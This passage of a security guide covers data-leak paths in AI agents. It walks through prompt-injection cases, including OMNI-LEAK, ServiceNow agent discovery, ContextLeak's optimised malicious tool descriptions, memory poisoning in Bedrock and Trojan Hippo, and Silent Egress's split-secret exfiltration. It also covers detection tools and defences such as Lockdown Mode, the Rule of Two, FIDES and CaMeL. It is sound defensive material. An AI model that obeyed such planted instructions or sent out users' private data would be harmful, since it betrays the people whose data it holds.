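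Messages between agents are worth checking even when the final output looks clean. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models on tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, and reported a leak rate of 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs. A leak between agents does not necessarily reach an outsider, but it gives private data to an agent whose outbound channels the reviewer may not have considered.

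### A database agent and an email agent

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a pair of agents much like the reader and the publisher. One used a staff database to answer questions, and the other sent email notifications. A third agent, the orchestrator, received the user's request and divided the work between them.

The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only for users with the necessary privileges, so an attacker without them could not get the numbers directly. The attacker put instructions in a text field of the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the field, fetched the numbers and returned them with an instruction to send them on. The orchestrator then had the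 notification agent email them to the attacker.

The database agent and the notification agent had no information about each other, but the leak still happened because the orchestrator connected them.

The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in one version that used the database's layout and another that didn't. With five user questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions, this made 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as a success only if the correct data reached the correct address. At least one attack worked on four of the five models. None worked on Claude Sonnet 4, though other attacks might.

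Access control worked as designed here, as it had in EchoLeak, so the reviewer has to draw the diagram for the most privileged user who might start a session.

### ServiceNow Now Assist: agents that find each other

The agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist could find each other through a feature called agent discovery, whereas the designers had deliberately connected the agents in the staff database test. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November 2025 that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had used agent discovery to reach data through a stronger agent.

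Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. The attack had four steps:

1. The user filed a ticket with instructions in its description.
2. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it.
3. The instructions called for reading a confidential ticket and copying its text into the attacker's ticket. They also suggested finding other agents if the first could not do this, and the platform brought in one that could read and edit records.
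4. The user opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the instructions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The attacker could read the ticket from inside the company's system, so no data had to leave it. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email record contents to an outside address.

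Several settings determined whether the attack could work:

| Setting | Default | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both available models supported discovery | A model without discovery, if ServiceNow offers one |
| Team | Agents deployed to the same chat channel joined one team | A separate team for each task |
| Discoverable | On for every published agent | Off for agents that others don't need |
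| Tool execution | Set for each tool | User approval for tools that edit records or send email |
| Override that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one does | Off | Off |

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation, so customers have to change the settings themselves. Putting the agents in separate teams would have stopped the one categorising the ticket from reaching the one that could edit records. Requiring an administrator's approval would also have helped, but only if the administrator noticed that categorising one ticket involved copying text from another and questioned it.

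The reviewer should diagram a team of discoverable agents as one session that combines all their private stores and outbound channels. This combined set can change without anyone editing the agent under review. If a colleague publishes a new agent to the same channel, it joins the team by default, and any earlier review is out of date.

### Files that agents share

Agents that never exchange messages can still pass data through a file. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a study of assistants like OpenClaw, describes how this can happen without an attacker when two agents share a workspace. One agent reviews the full configuration for a legitimate reason and saves the result, including passwords. The other starts later and loads the saved file, which puts the passwords in its context even if it is working for a different user.

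Checking each action as it happens may not catch such a flow, because saving a file and loading a file are both normal. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes labels that stay with a file and record how trustworthy its source is and whether it contains sensitive data. The paper compares this system with simpler rules on 12 five-step attacks and 12 harmless workflows. A policy that judged each action separately missed 4 of the 12 attacks. A rule that used only a single label, tainted or not, rejected 10 of the 12 harmless workflows. The proposed system stopped every attack and allowed every harmless workflow, but the sample was small.

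### ContextLeak: the conversation as a tool argument

Each tool call also sends data to the tool in its arguments, the values the model fills in. A weather tool, for example, needs the name of a city. If another company runs the tool, that company receives whatever the model puts in the arguments.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious tool can obtain much more than a city. The agent has to choose the tool, it has to include its context in the arguments, and the tool's code has to send those arguments to the attacker. Most earlier attacks concentrated on the first and third steps. Hu and colleagues' hostile logging tool relied on a description that presented the call as mandatory. ContextLeak's descriptions contain no such command and instead present the tool as a sensible starting point for a type of task, and the user's full request or conversation as information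 the tool needs to work correctly.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-3-8B, to write the tools' names and descriptions. In each of 300 training rounds, the model wrote 512 candidates, and the researchers tested each one on an agent that had a simulated user's data. A candidate scored 0 if the agent ignored the tool. Otherwise it scored 1 + R, where R ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the arguments the agent passed to the tool matched the user's context in wording and length. The model used lessons from earlier successes and failures to write the next candidates.

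They then tested the finished tools on 200 new simulated users. The table shows how often agents chose the malicious tool, depending on what it was designed to collect.

| Model behind the agent | User's request | Conversation history | List of installed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

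When these agents chose the tool, they usually disclosed most of the information it required. On a scale where 1 is an exact copy, the arguments scored 0.91 to 0.99 for the request and 0.85 to 0.94 for the history. The arguments also included 65% to 92% of the installed tools' names.

In a test on a real product, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and the copied history then scored 0.77. The lower rate may be partly because this agent had 20 tools to choose from, while the simulated users in training had three to five harmless ones. Jia and colleagues found that the attack on tool lists weakened as the number of tools grew. But the attacker gets another chance with each new task as long as the user keeps the tool installed.

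The agent usually called only the malicious tool, so the attack collected what the user had typed and the earlier conversation, but not mail or files that other tools might have returned. One installed tool can still complete a leak path in a session with no mailbox or drive, because the tool's description is an untrusted source, its arguments are an outbound channel, and the conversation is private data.

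Jia and colleagues tested two types of defence. The first was a model trained to resist prompt injection. Two such models, StruQ and SecAlign, selected the tool that collects requests 8% and 10% of the time, down from 43%, while a third, Meta-SecAlign, still selected it 42% of the time. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models having become worse at using tools in general. The evidence for this is mixed. SecAlign passed worse arguments to tools, but it chose the correct tool 17% of the time, compared with 18% for the original model. Both rates are so low that these results are a poor basis for judging either the attack or the defence.

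The second type was a detector that examines tool descriptions before installation. Four detectors rarely flagged harmless tools, but they missed 97% to 100% of the malicious descriptions. One built specifically for MCP tools missed all 200. The detectors searched for suspicious instructions, and these descriptions resembled ordinary documentation.

The reviewer can look at a tool's parameters instead of its wording. A field that accepts one of 1,000 city names can carry only about 10 bits per call. A free-text "context" field can carry the whole conversation, so the diagram should have an arrow from the context window to whoever runs the tool. Some useful tools need such a field, and Jia and colleagues warn that strict checks on arguments would interfere with those tools.

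### Memory as a delayed flow between sessions

Memory can connect two sessions much as a message connects two agents, but the second session may happen months later. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published on October 9, 2025, demonstrates this with a travel chatbot built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation and saved the summary to memory. Amazon's service added that summary to the chatbot's standing instructions in later sessions.

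The attack began when a user gave the chatbot a link to a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page inserted the attacker's instructions into the summary but left the chatbot's reply unchanged, so the user saw a normal answer. In a later session, the chatbot followed the instructions and used its web tool to send the user's conversation to the attacker's server.

A reviewer who checks each session separately could miss the leak path if the first session contained nothing private and the second read no web pages. The summary also moved the attacker's text from a web page into the standing instructions, where a model is more likely to obey it. Bedrock lets developers keep these summaries for up to 365 days, so the retention period belongs on the diagram, as it does for logs.

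Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon said customers could easily reduce the risk by turning on its Guardrails filter, but Unit 42 had left the filter off, so the demonstration doesn't test that claim. Each user's memory was separate, which limited the attack to one victim, but a shared memory would spread the effect to other users. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the default AgentCore role that let an agent read other agents' memories also let it alter them.

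Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, tested this type of attack on a simulated email assistant with four memory designs. The attacker sent one email, which planted an instruction that became active only when the user later discussed a subject such as tax or health. When an automated search refined the attacks, the success rate reached 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% for GPT-5-mini, in each case with the most vulnerable memory design. The instruction could still work after 100 harmless sessions. Four defences cut the success rate to 0–5% in most configurations, but some of them made the assistant much less useful for certain tasks.

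*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested six defences, and only removing the tool that recalls memories consistently disrupted the attack. Filters failed because the malicious text either bypassed them or looked like a legitimate company policy. Several models from Google and OpenAI leaked data in all ten runs, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save the malicious instruction. Three models leaked nothing when later asked to draft an email but did leak when asked to send one, so a model that passes one test may still leak data in other tasks.

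The chat window may not show that anything has entered memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a test of OpenClaw in which the user asked for a summary of unread emails. The summary left out the attacker's message, but the assistant had saved text from it to the user's permanent profile. To test for this, a reviewer can email the assistant a harmless instruction to remember a made-up fact, ask for a summary, and then look for the fact in the memory store itself.

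## How many flows reviewers and automated tools find

Emailing an assistant a made-up fact and then looking for it in memory tests only a route the reviewer already suspects. Measuring how many routes reviewers miss is harder, because someone has to know in advance which routes they should find. Researchers have measured this for people using STRIDE, Microsoft's diagram-based method, on ordinary software, and in 2026 for tools that examine agents automatically. The people missed most of the known threats. The tools did much better, but mainly in tests built by their own developers.

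### Students using STRIDE

The first measurement came in 2015 from Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*. They observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. After three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, teams of three to five analysed a system for producing and selling digital newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation. Ten teams analysed a version without security controls, and a year later four more analysed one with logins and access rules. Security experts decided which threats in a published catalogue applied to the system and compared the teams' reports with that list.

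| | Without security controls | With logins and access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per person-hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats missed | 64% | 69% |

The hourly rates exclude the time spent writing up the threats, which halved the first figure to 0.9.

Individual teams' results varied widely around the averages. One of the first ten teams found 53 threats and missed only 2, though it reported 15 wrong ones. Another found 8 and missed 52, and half the teams found a quarter or less of the threats they should have found. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats.

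Information disclosure, the category that includes leaks, was one of the two categories with the most missed threats. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that the teams kept missing, and thought the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the teams. Students in the first ten teams typically rated each step as easy or normal and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Students in the four later teams typically rated drawing the diagram as hard.

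Combining separate reviews should help if different teams miss different threats. A team that misses 64% of threats finds 36%. If misses were independent, two teams would together find 1 − 0.64² ≈ 59% and three would find 1 − 0.64³ ≈ 74%. Real teams share some blind spots, so these combined figures are probably too high.

Two separate reviews also give a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 9 outbound channels and another finds 8, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 9, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the channels, there are 8 ÷ (2/3) = 12. The two reviewers found 9 + 8 − 6 = 11 between them, so about one is still missing. This estimate is too low if some channels are too obscure for either reviewer to think of, as hidden channels often are.

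The study did not measure flows left off the diagram. The experts judged the first ten teams' diagrams correct, yet those teams still missed 64% of the threats. A reviewer of an agent also has to discover that a chat window loads pictures or that a file service follows links. But someone looking only for leaks has to consider one category of threat instead of six.

### Later studies and professional reviewers

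In another version of STRIDE, the reviewer checks each interaction, which is a data flow and the elements at both ends. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared this with checking single elements, using 45 master's students who analysed a home monitoring system. Teams that checked interactions did somewhat better, but the differences in precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) and productivity were not statistically significant. The results also did not show that the two versions were equally good. The replication did not compare missed threats, for which the original 2018 experiment found a significant difference.

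The order of work may matter more. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last, but they found fewer medium- and low-priority threats and finished later. A reviewer of the supplier assistant could apply this by starting with the store that would do the most harm if it leaked, probably the credentials, and tracing every path out of it.

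It is unclear how far the student results apply to professionals. Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students did about as well as professionals at selecting requirements and estimating schedules, but finding attacks is a different skill. Mbaka and Tuma mention studies of experts that report very high accuracy, though a reviewer can be right about every threat they report and still miss many others. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies examine how organisations use threat modelling.

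Experience should help with known routes. A reviewer who has read about EchoLeak will check whether an assistant's replies can load images, and most students probably wouldn't. But the professionals who designed Copilot had permitted the Teams server that relayed the data. None of these four studies involved an AI agent, so we can't use their percentages to predict how much a reviewer would miss in one. They are still a reason not to treat a completed checklist as evidence that nothing is missing.

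### Checking elements and checking paths

Critics of STRIDE object that it examines the diagram one element at a time. According to Scandariato and colleagues, Dhillon complained that this was slow and proposed searching the diagram for 35 known patterns of interaction instead. Dhillon reported that this approach found threats as effectively in less time, but the evidence, from 30 industrial projects, was anecdotal.

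For agents, attacks in which every step is permitted are a bigger problem than speed. Suppose a PDF tells the supplier assistant to search the web for a rival's price. The assistant is allowed to read PDFs, open the shared drive and use the search tool. A reviewer who checks each permission separately will approve all three and miss the leak. Checking each interaction has the same weakness, because an interaction covers only one arrow and the leak involves three.

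The reviewer can answer this objection by searching the same diagram by path, as the manual procedure does when it enumerates leak paths. In the example, this search would connect the drive to the search company through the context window, which the PDF also enters. A path search still can't find an arrow that nobody drew. The number of paths also grows quickly with the number of tools, so the search suits a computer better than a person.

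### AgentRaft: searching every chain of tools

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates such a search, looking for data over-exposure, in which an agent sends out more data than the user intended or the task needs. This can happen without an attacker. In one example, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor, and the agent also sends the card number and security code.

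They define the over-exposed data as

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total.

D_total is everything the agent retrieved, D_trans is what it sent, D_int is what the user wanted to send, and D_nec is what the receiving tool needs for the task. The backslash means "except". In the example, the agent sent all four items and the user wanted to send only two, so D_OE contains the card number and the security code.

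AgentRaft works in four steps:

1. It links two functions if the output of one can serve as input to the other. A comparison of data types suggests the links, and a language model removes those that make no sense.
2. It finds every path without loops from a function that reads user data to one that sends data to a third party.
3. A language model writes requests meant to lead the agent along each path, asking it to send only some of the data.
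4. AgentRaft runs the agent and records what it sends. Three language models then vote on whether the task required each extra item.

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public directory, but tested four agents of their own with 121 functions in total. AgentRaft found 608 paths, and the agents over-exposed data on 347 of them (57%) and in 1,158 of 3,035 individual requests (38%). Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use, because AgentRaft generated the requests to expose the problem.

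They also compared AgentRaft with three simpler versions on the office agent, for which they counted 94 over-exposing paths. Each version had 150 requests.

| How the requests were written | Who judged the results | Paths found, of 94 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | One model | 9 |
| At random | Three models | 11 |
| From the graph of functions | One model | 55 |
| From the graph of functions | Three models | 93 |

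The graph accounted for most of the difference, which supports searching by path. But AgentRaft reported 94 paths for this agent in its full run, so the 93 seems to measure how quickly the tool can repeat its own result rather than the share of all such paths it finds. A check of the graphs for all four agents found 301 correct links, 11 false ones and 20 missing ones. A missing link can hide every path that runs through it, and further requests along the known paths would not reveal the gap.

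The gain from voting is harder to explain. In a sample of data fields checked by hand, the three models working alone wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42 of the 94 fields that the agent had good reason to send, for a total of 112 wrong flags. Even if every field had one wrong flag, the other 18 would have to fall on at least nine fields, because each field could get only two more. A majority vote on these verdicts would therefore get at least nine fields wrong. Lin and colleagues report only four errors for the panel, so something besides the vote must have helped, perhaps different runs or instructions.

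### Taint tracking and a reworded secret

AgentRaft labels the data fields that the user did not ask to send and looks for them in what the agent sends. This is a form of taint tracking, which labels data from a chosen source and everything derived from it. If labelled data reaches a sink, such as a function that sends email, the tracker raises an alarm. In an ordinary program, the tracker can follow data from one memory location to the next, but it can't trace data through a language model this way.

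Suppose an email in the buyer's mailbox reads "Northgate offers 412 dollars per unit," and the assistant summarizes it in the shared sheet as "The cheapest bid is four hundred and twelve each." The summary copies no words from the email, but any supplier who opens the sheet learns the price.

A tracker that looks for copied words would miss this leak. A tracker that labels everything written after the assistant opened the email would catch it but also flag "Tuesday's delivery is on time." To avoid both errors, a tracker has to infer whether the summary depends on the email, and it will sometimes be wrong.

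### NeuroTaint: missed flows and false alarms

NeuroTaint, the log-based tracker by Cai and colleagues, makes this judgement in stages, starting with the check that takes the least computation. It first searches the agent's output for a unique marker it added to the source text. It then checks for shared wording, for similar meaning, and for similar meaning in any one part of a long source. It tests whether the tool call depended on the source only if all these checks fail. This last test can catch a web page that makes the agent choose a different tool without contributing any text.

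Half of the 400 test scenarios used by Cai and colleagues contained a real flow from source to sink. The team also tried adding a language model as a second reviewer, which decided whether each flow NeuroTaint flagged was unsafe enough to block. FIDES is the earlier system that relies on labels and known paths.

| Method | Real flows missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 92 | 106 |
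| NeuroTaint | 13 | 16 |
| NeuroTaint, then GPT-4.1 mini | 74 | 0 |
| NeuroTaint, then GPT-4.1 | 31 | 1 |
| NeuroTaint, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 1 |
| NeuroTaint, then Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 0 |

The last five rows show the trade-off between missed flows and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini both removed all 16 false alarms, but Claude Opus 4.6 also dismissed 8 real flows and GPT-4.1 mini dismissed 61. The right balance depends on how much harm a missed flow would do and how many alarms someone has time to read.

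FIDES flagged 54% of the real flows and 53% of the harmless scenarios, so it did little better than chance on this test. It raised no alarms for 4 of the 20 agent frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. FIDES and NeuroTaint scored almost the same on two older public sets of unsafe agent behaviour, so NeuroTaint's large advantage appears only on the test its developers wrote.

NeuroTaint raised false alarms when the output was on the same subject as the source but did not come from it. The test included 14 harmless scenarios of this kind, and NeuroTaint flagged all of them. The supplier assistant would produce many such cases, because nearly everything it reads and writes concerns prices and delivery dates.

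False alarms also matter more when real leaks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 flows are real leaks. At the rates in the table, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of them and raise 9,900 × 0.08 = 792 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would point to a real leak.

The count of 16 false alarms may understate how many the tool would raise in real use. Cai and colleagues normally counted two texts as similar in meaning if they scored at least 0.60, but required 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these policies applied to the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the stricter threshold would have prevented some false alarms. A company using the tool could not set a stricter threshold for harmless flows, because it would not know in advance which flows were harmless.

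### Silent Egress: counting requests that arrive

AgentRaft and NeuroTaint work from the agent's own records. *Silent Egress*, by researchers at eBay, instead counts a leak when a request arrives at a server the researchers control. Their agent ran on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with a made-up secret in its context. The user asked it to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to that server.

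The researchers put the instruction in one of four places, including the page's title and its description, which most readers never see. They had the agent reach the page either directly or through redirects, and they requested the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations (4 × 2 × 2) 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

A request reached the researchers' server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these, the agent's reply looked harmless, so a reviewer who read only the replies would have noticed about 21. No request arrived in another 120 runs with harmless pages.

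An arriving request does not prove that the secret was in it. The results for the 16 combinations can be added up as follows:

| How the page asked for the secret | Runs | A request arrived | The first request held recognisable secret data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 240 | 238 | 232 |
| In four pieces | 240 | 185 | 63 |
| Total | 480 | 423 | 295 |

When the page asked for the secret in pieces, most first requests contained nothing that the researchers' check recognised. *Silent Egress* presents this as a way to evade filters that inspect one request at a time, but the small model may instead have failed to follow the instruction and sent requests without the secret. Counting requests is therefore a good way to find an open channel, but a reviewer still has to determine what each request contained.

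The researchers deliberately made the attack easy, so the 88% is not an estimate for commercial products. The secret was already in the context, and the agent had only minimal standing instructions. *Silent Egress* argues that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Cai and colleagues found evidence for the opposite. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the share of intended flows that NeuroTaint detected fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before any data reached a sink, though more than half still got through.

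### What each method cannot see

A low miss rate covers only the kinds of flow that a method can observe.

| Method | What it examines | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a diagram | The elements and arrows that someone drew | Any flow missing from the diagram |
| AgentRaft | Data passed between listed functions | Requests made by other programs, such as the user's browser |
| NeuroTaint | The agent's log and a list of sources and sinks | Requests that the log does not record, such as DNS lookups |
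| Silent Egress | Web requests that reach the test server | Data that goes elsewhere or leaves by DNS or timing |

A tracker that counted only tool calls as sinks would have missed EchoLeak, where the data left through a picture in the model's reply. A reviewer could add the displayed reply as a sink, but an assistant's reply is supposed to contain the user's private data, so nearly every answer would raise an alarm. The tracker would also have to identify which picture addresses the user's browser will request, which the agent's log doesn't show.

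Counting requests at the receiving server can fill this gap if the test includes the real chat window. The server then records the picture request even if a relay such as the Teams server passed it on. *Silent Egress* did not include a real chat window or test DNS. To record DNS lookups as well, the reviewer has to run the name server for the test domain, as the researchers who tested the code sandboxes did.

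The methods work better together. A search like AgentRaft's can find chains of tools to test, a test server can show whether anything arrives, and a tracker can help identify which source caused it. None of them can follow data inside another company's systems. If the buyer's company sends its logs to a monitoring supplier, a test server won't detect the supplier's employees reading them. The reviewer has to rely on what the supplier says about who can read the logs and how long it keeps them for that part of the diagram.

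## What to do with an open route: remove, restrict or monitor it

For each leak path a reviewer finds, the company can remove the untrusted source, the private store or the outbound channel. If the task needs all three, the company can restrict what may pass along the path, ask a person to approve each transfer, or allow the flow and monitor it. Removal works whatever the model does, but it usually sacrifices the most functionality. Monitoring barely affects the user, but it reveals a leak only after it has happened.

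### Decisions for the supplier assistant

With telemetry and a team chat added, the supplier assistant has 3 untrusted sources, 4 private stores and 13 outbound channels, or 156 candidate leak paths. The stores are a good place to start because the task needs little of what the assistant can open. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. If the company gives the assistant access to only the delivery sheet, the shared drive is no longer a store. Keeping the credentials where no tool can read them removes another store, which leaves the mailbox and memory.

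The company could then treat the channels like this:

| Outbound channels | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| URL fetch, search, sub-agents | Remove | No reading of linked pages |
| DNS | Remove the sandbox's resolver | None for this task |
| Displayed reply, pictures in the log viewer | Remove by showing plain text | No pictures or live links |
| Sent mail | Remove the outside observers: plain text, to the buyer only | No replies to suppliers |
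| Sites linked in chat posts | Remove link previews and live links | Less convenient posts |
| Shared sheet | Restrict to a valid delivery date | No comments |
| Notification | Restrict to a fixed text | No summary on the lock screen |
| Telemetry | Restrict to times and error codes | Harder debugging |
| Members of the chat | Ask the buyer before each post | The buyer's time |
| Log readers | Monitor who opens the log | Little |

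This removes eight channels. It also removes a source, because the assistant can no longer open suppliers' web pages. That leaves 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 paths.

The remaining channels can still leak information. A delivery date within the next year can take 365 values, so two dates could encode any whole-dollar price up to 133,225 dollars. But the dates would be wrong, and the buyer would probably notice when the parts didn't arrive on them.

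### OpenAI's sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes a similar analysis for ChatGPT. An attacker needs a way to influence the system (a source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link (a sink).

OpenAI argues that filtering the source is not enough, because the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering. Its example is a 2025 email that reads like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring and asks the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. A filter would have to detect that such an email was deceptive, often without any information about the company.

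OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so their employer caps the refunds. ChatGPT's equivalent of this cap is Safe Url, the check behind its link-safety rule. Safe Url also covers searches in Deep Research and page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

### Lockdown Mode: removing the sinks

Lockdown Mode goes further and turns many of ChatGPT's sinks off. OpenAI introduced it for business and institutional plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls it deterministic, meaning that the restrictions don't depend on a model judging whether a request looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, lists the main ones:

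| Capability | With Lockdown Mode on | Route this closes or narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | Requests to an attacker's web server |
| Pictures in replies | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web | Private data in a picture's address |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Long series of searches, page visits and actions |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The user can't approve network access | Requests made by that code |
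| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Requests for files at addresses an attacker chose |

The restrictions make the product considerably less useful. Search results may be out of date or missing, and users lose the most autonomous features. Personal accounts also lose the finance and shopping features, along with any live connection to an outside service that conflicts with the restrictions. OpenAI originally said the mode was for a small, highly security-conscious group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. By June it was also suggesting that people turn it on while working with sensitive material.

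Lockdown Mode leaves several routes open. It doesn't affect memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so the administrator has to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against any action that writes data unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the effect. By that standard, an app that edits the supplier assistant's sheet is high-risk, because suppliers can open the sheet.

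Hostile instructions can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode through an uploaded file or a cached page. They could make an answer wrong and might enter memory. If the user then turns Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, that chat could read the planted memory with every sink available. The reviewer should therefore draw locked and unlocked chats as linked sessions unless memory is off.

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode stops data from leaving. The mode's list of restrictions doesn't mention DNS lookups from the code sandbox, the channel that Check Point found and OpenAI closed in February, so a reviewer should repeat Check Point's test with Lockdown Mode on.

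### Meta's Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode always cuts on the outbound side. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October 2025, leaves the choice to the designer. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
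- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its property C is broader because it covers changes of state, such as deleting a file, as well as sending data out. If a task needs all three of the rule's properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

In Meta's example of an email assistant, a BC design reads mail only from trusted senders, an AC design has no access to real private data, and an AB design sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. BC is a poor fit for the supplier assistant because it would have to trust mail from suppliers, who might want a rival's price. AC can't summarise the buyer's mailbox. That leaves AB, which roughly matches the decisions in the table above.

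An agent can also change configuration during a session. Meta describes one that starts with A and C, browsing the internet, and then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. This is safe only if every outbound channel closes at that moment, including the displayed reply and DNS. Classifying an agent by the three properties is much quicker than drawing a diagram, but a designer who has overlooked an outbound channel will classify the agent incorrectly.

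### Labels and checks: FIDES and CaMeL

Information-flow systems try to keep all three properties and block only the dangerous combinations, by checking the labels on data before each tool call.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Cai and colleagues used as their baseline, gives each item two labels. One records whether the item came from a trusted source and the other who may read it. If Alice and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a text made from both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how it avoids labelling the whole conversation as untrusted:

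1. FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables, and the main model sees only the variables' names.
2. If the main model needs to know something about the contents, it asks a second model that has no tools.
3. The second model's answer also goes into a variable. The main model can pass it to another tool unread.
4. If the next step depends on the answer, the main model can open the variable. The design allows the answer to be limited to yes or no, such as whether an email asks for a meeting.
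5. Before each consequential tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy and refuses the call if they conflict.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The completion rates below are averages of their results across the four areas, in runs without an attack.

| Agent, running on GPT-4o | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
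|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding the data restored some of the lost functionality. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, but a better model won't remove some of the failures, because the policy causes them by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids after the agent has read untrusted text.

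CaMeL (2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes the plan from the user's request, a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted data, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. The plan is a Python program written before any tool has returned data, so a hostile email can influence which of its branches runs but can't add a step.

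More recently, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates to others. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%.

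The remaining attacks crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the coordinating agent copied into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the data to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own plan correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass untrusted data separately from instructions. The change reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered performance on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

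None of these tests used CaMeL's data policies, so the results show only how well CaMeL protects the plan. If the plan says to email a summary to the address in a document, an attacker who controls the document can supply the address. Someone has to write a data policy to prevent that.

Even with policies, the tracking has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL doesn't label an assignment that the program skips. Suppose a program changes a value from 0 to 1 only if the mailbox contains a rival's offer. If the value stays 0, it has no private label, but it still reveals that there is no offer. CaMeL also needs its own interpreter and, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), limits programs to a subset of Python without user-defined functions.

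FIDES raised many false alarms in the test by Cai and colleagues because it effectively treats any path from source to sink as strong evidence of a flow. That caution is more defensible in a system that blocks calls, but it also causes the system to refuse some of the user's tasks.

### Asking a person

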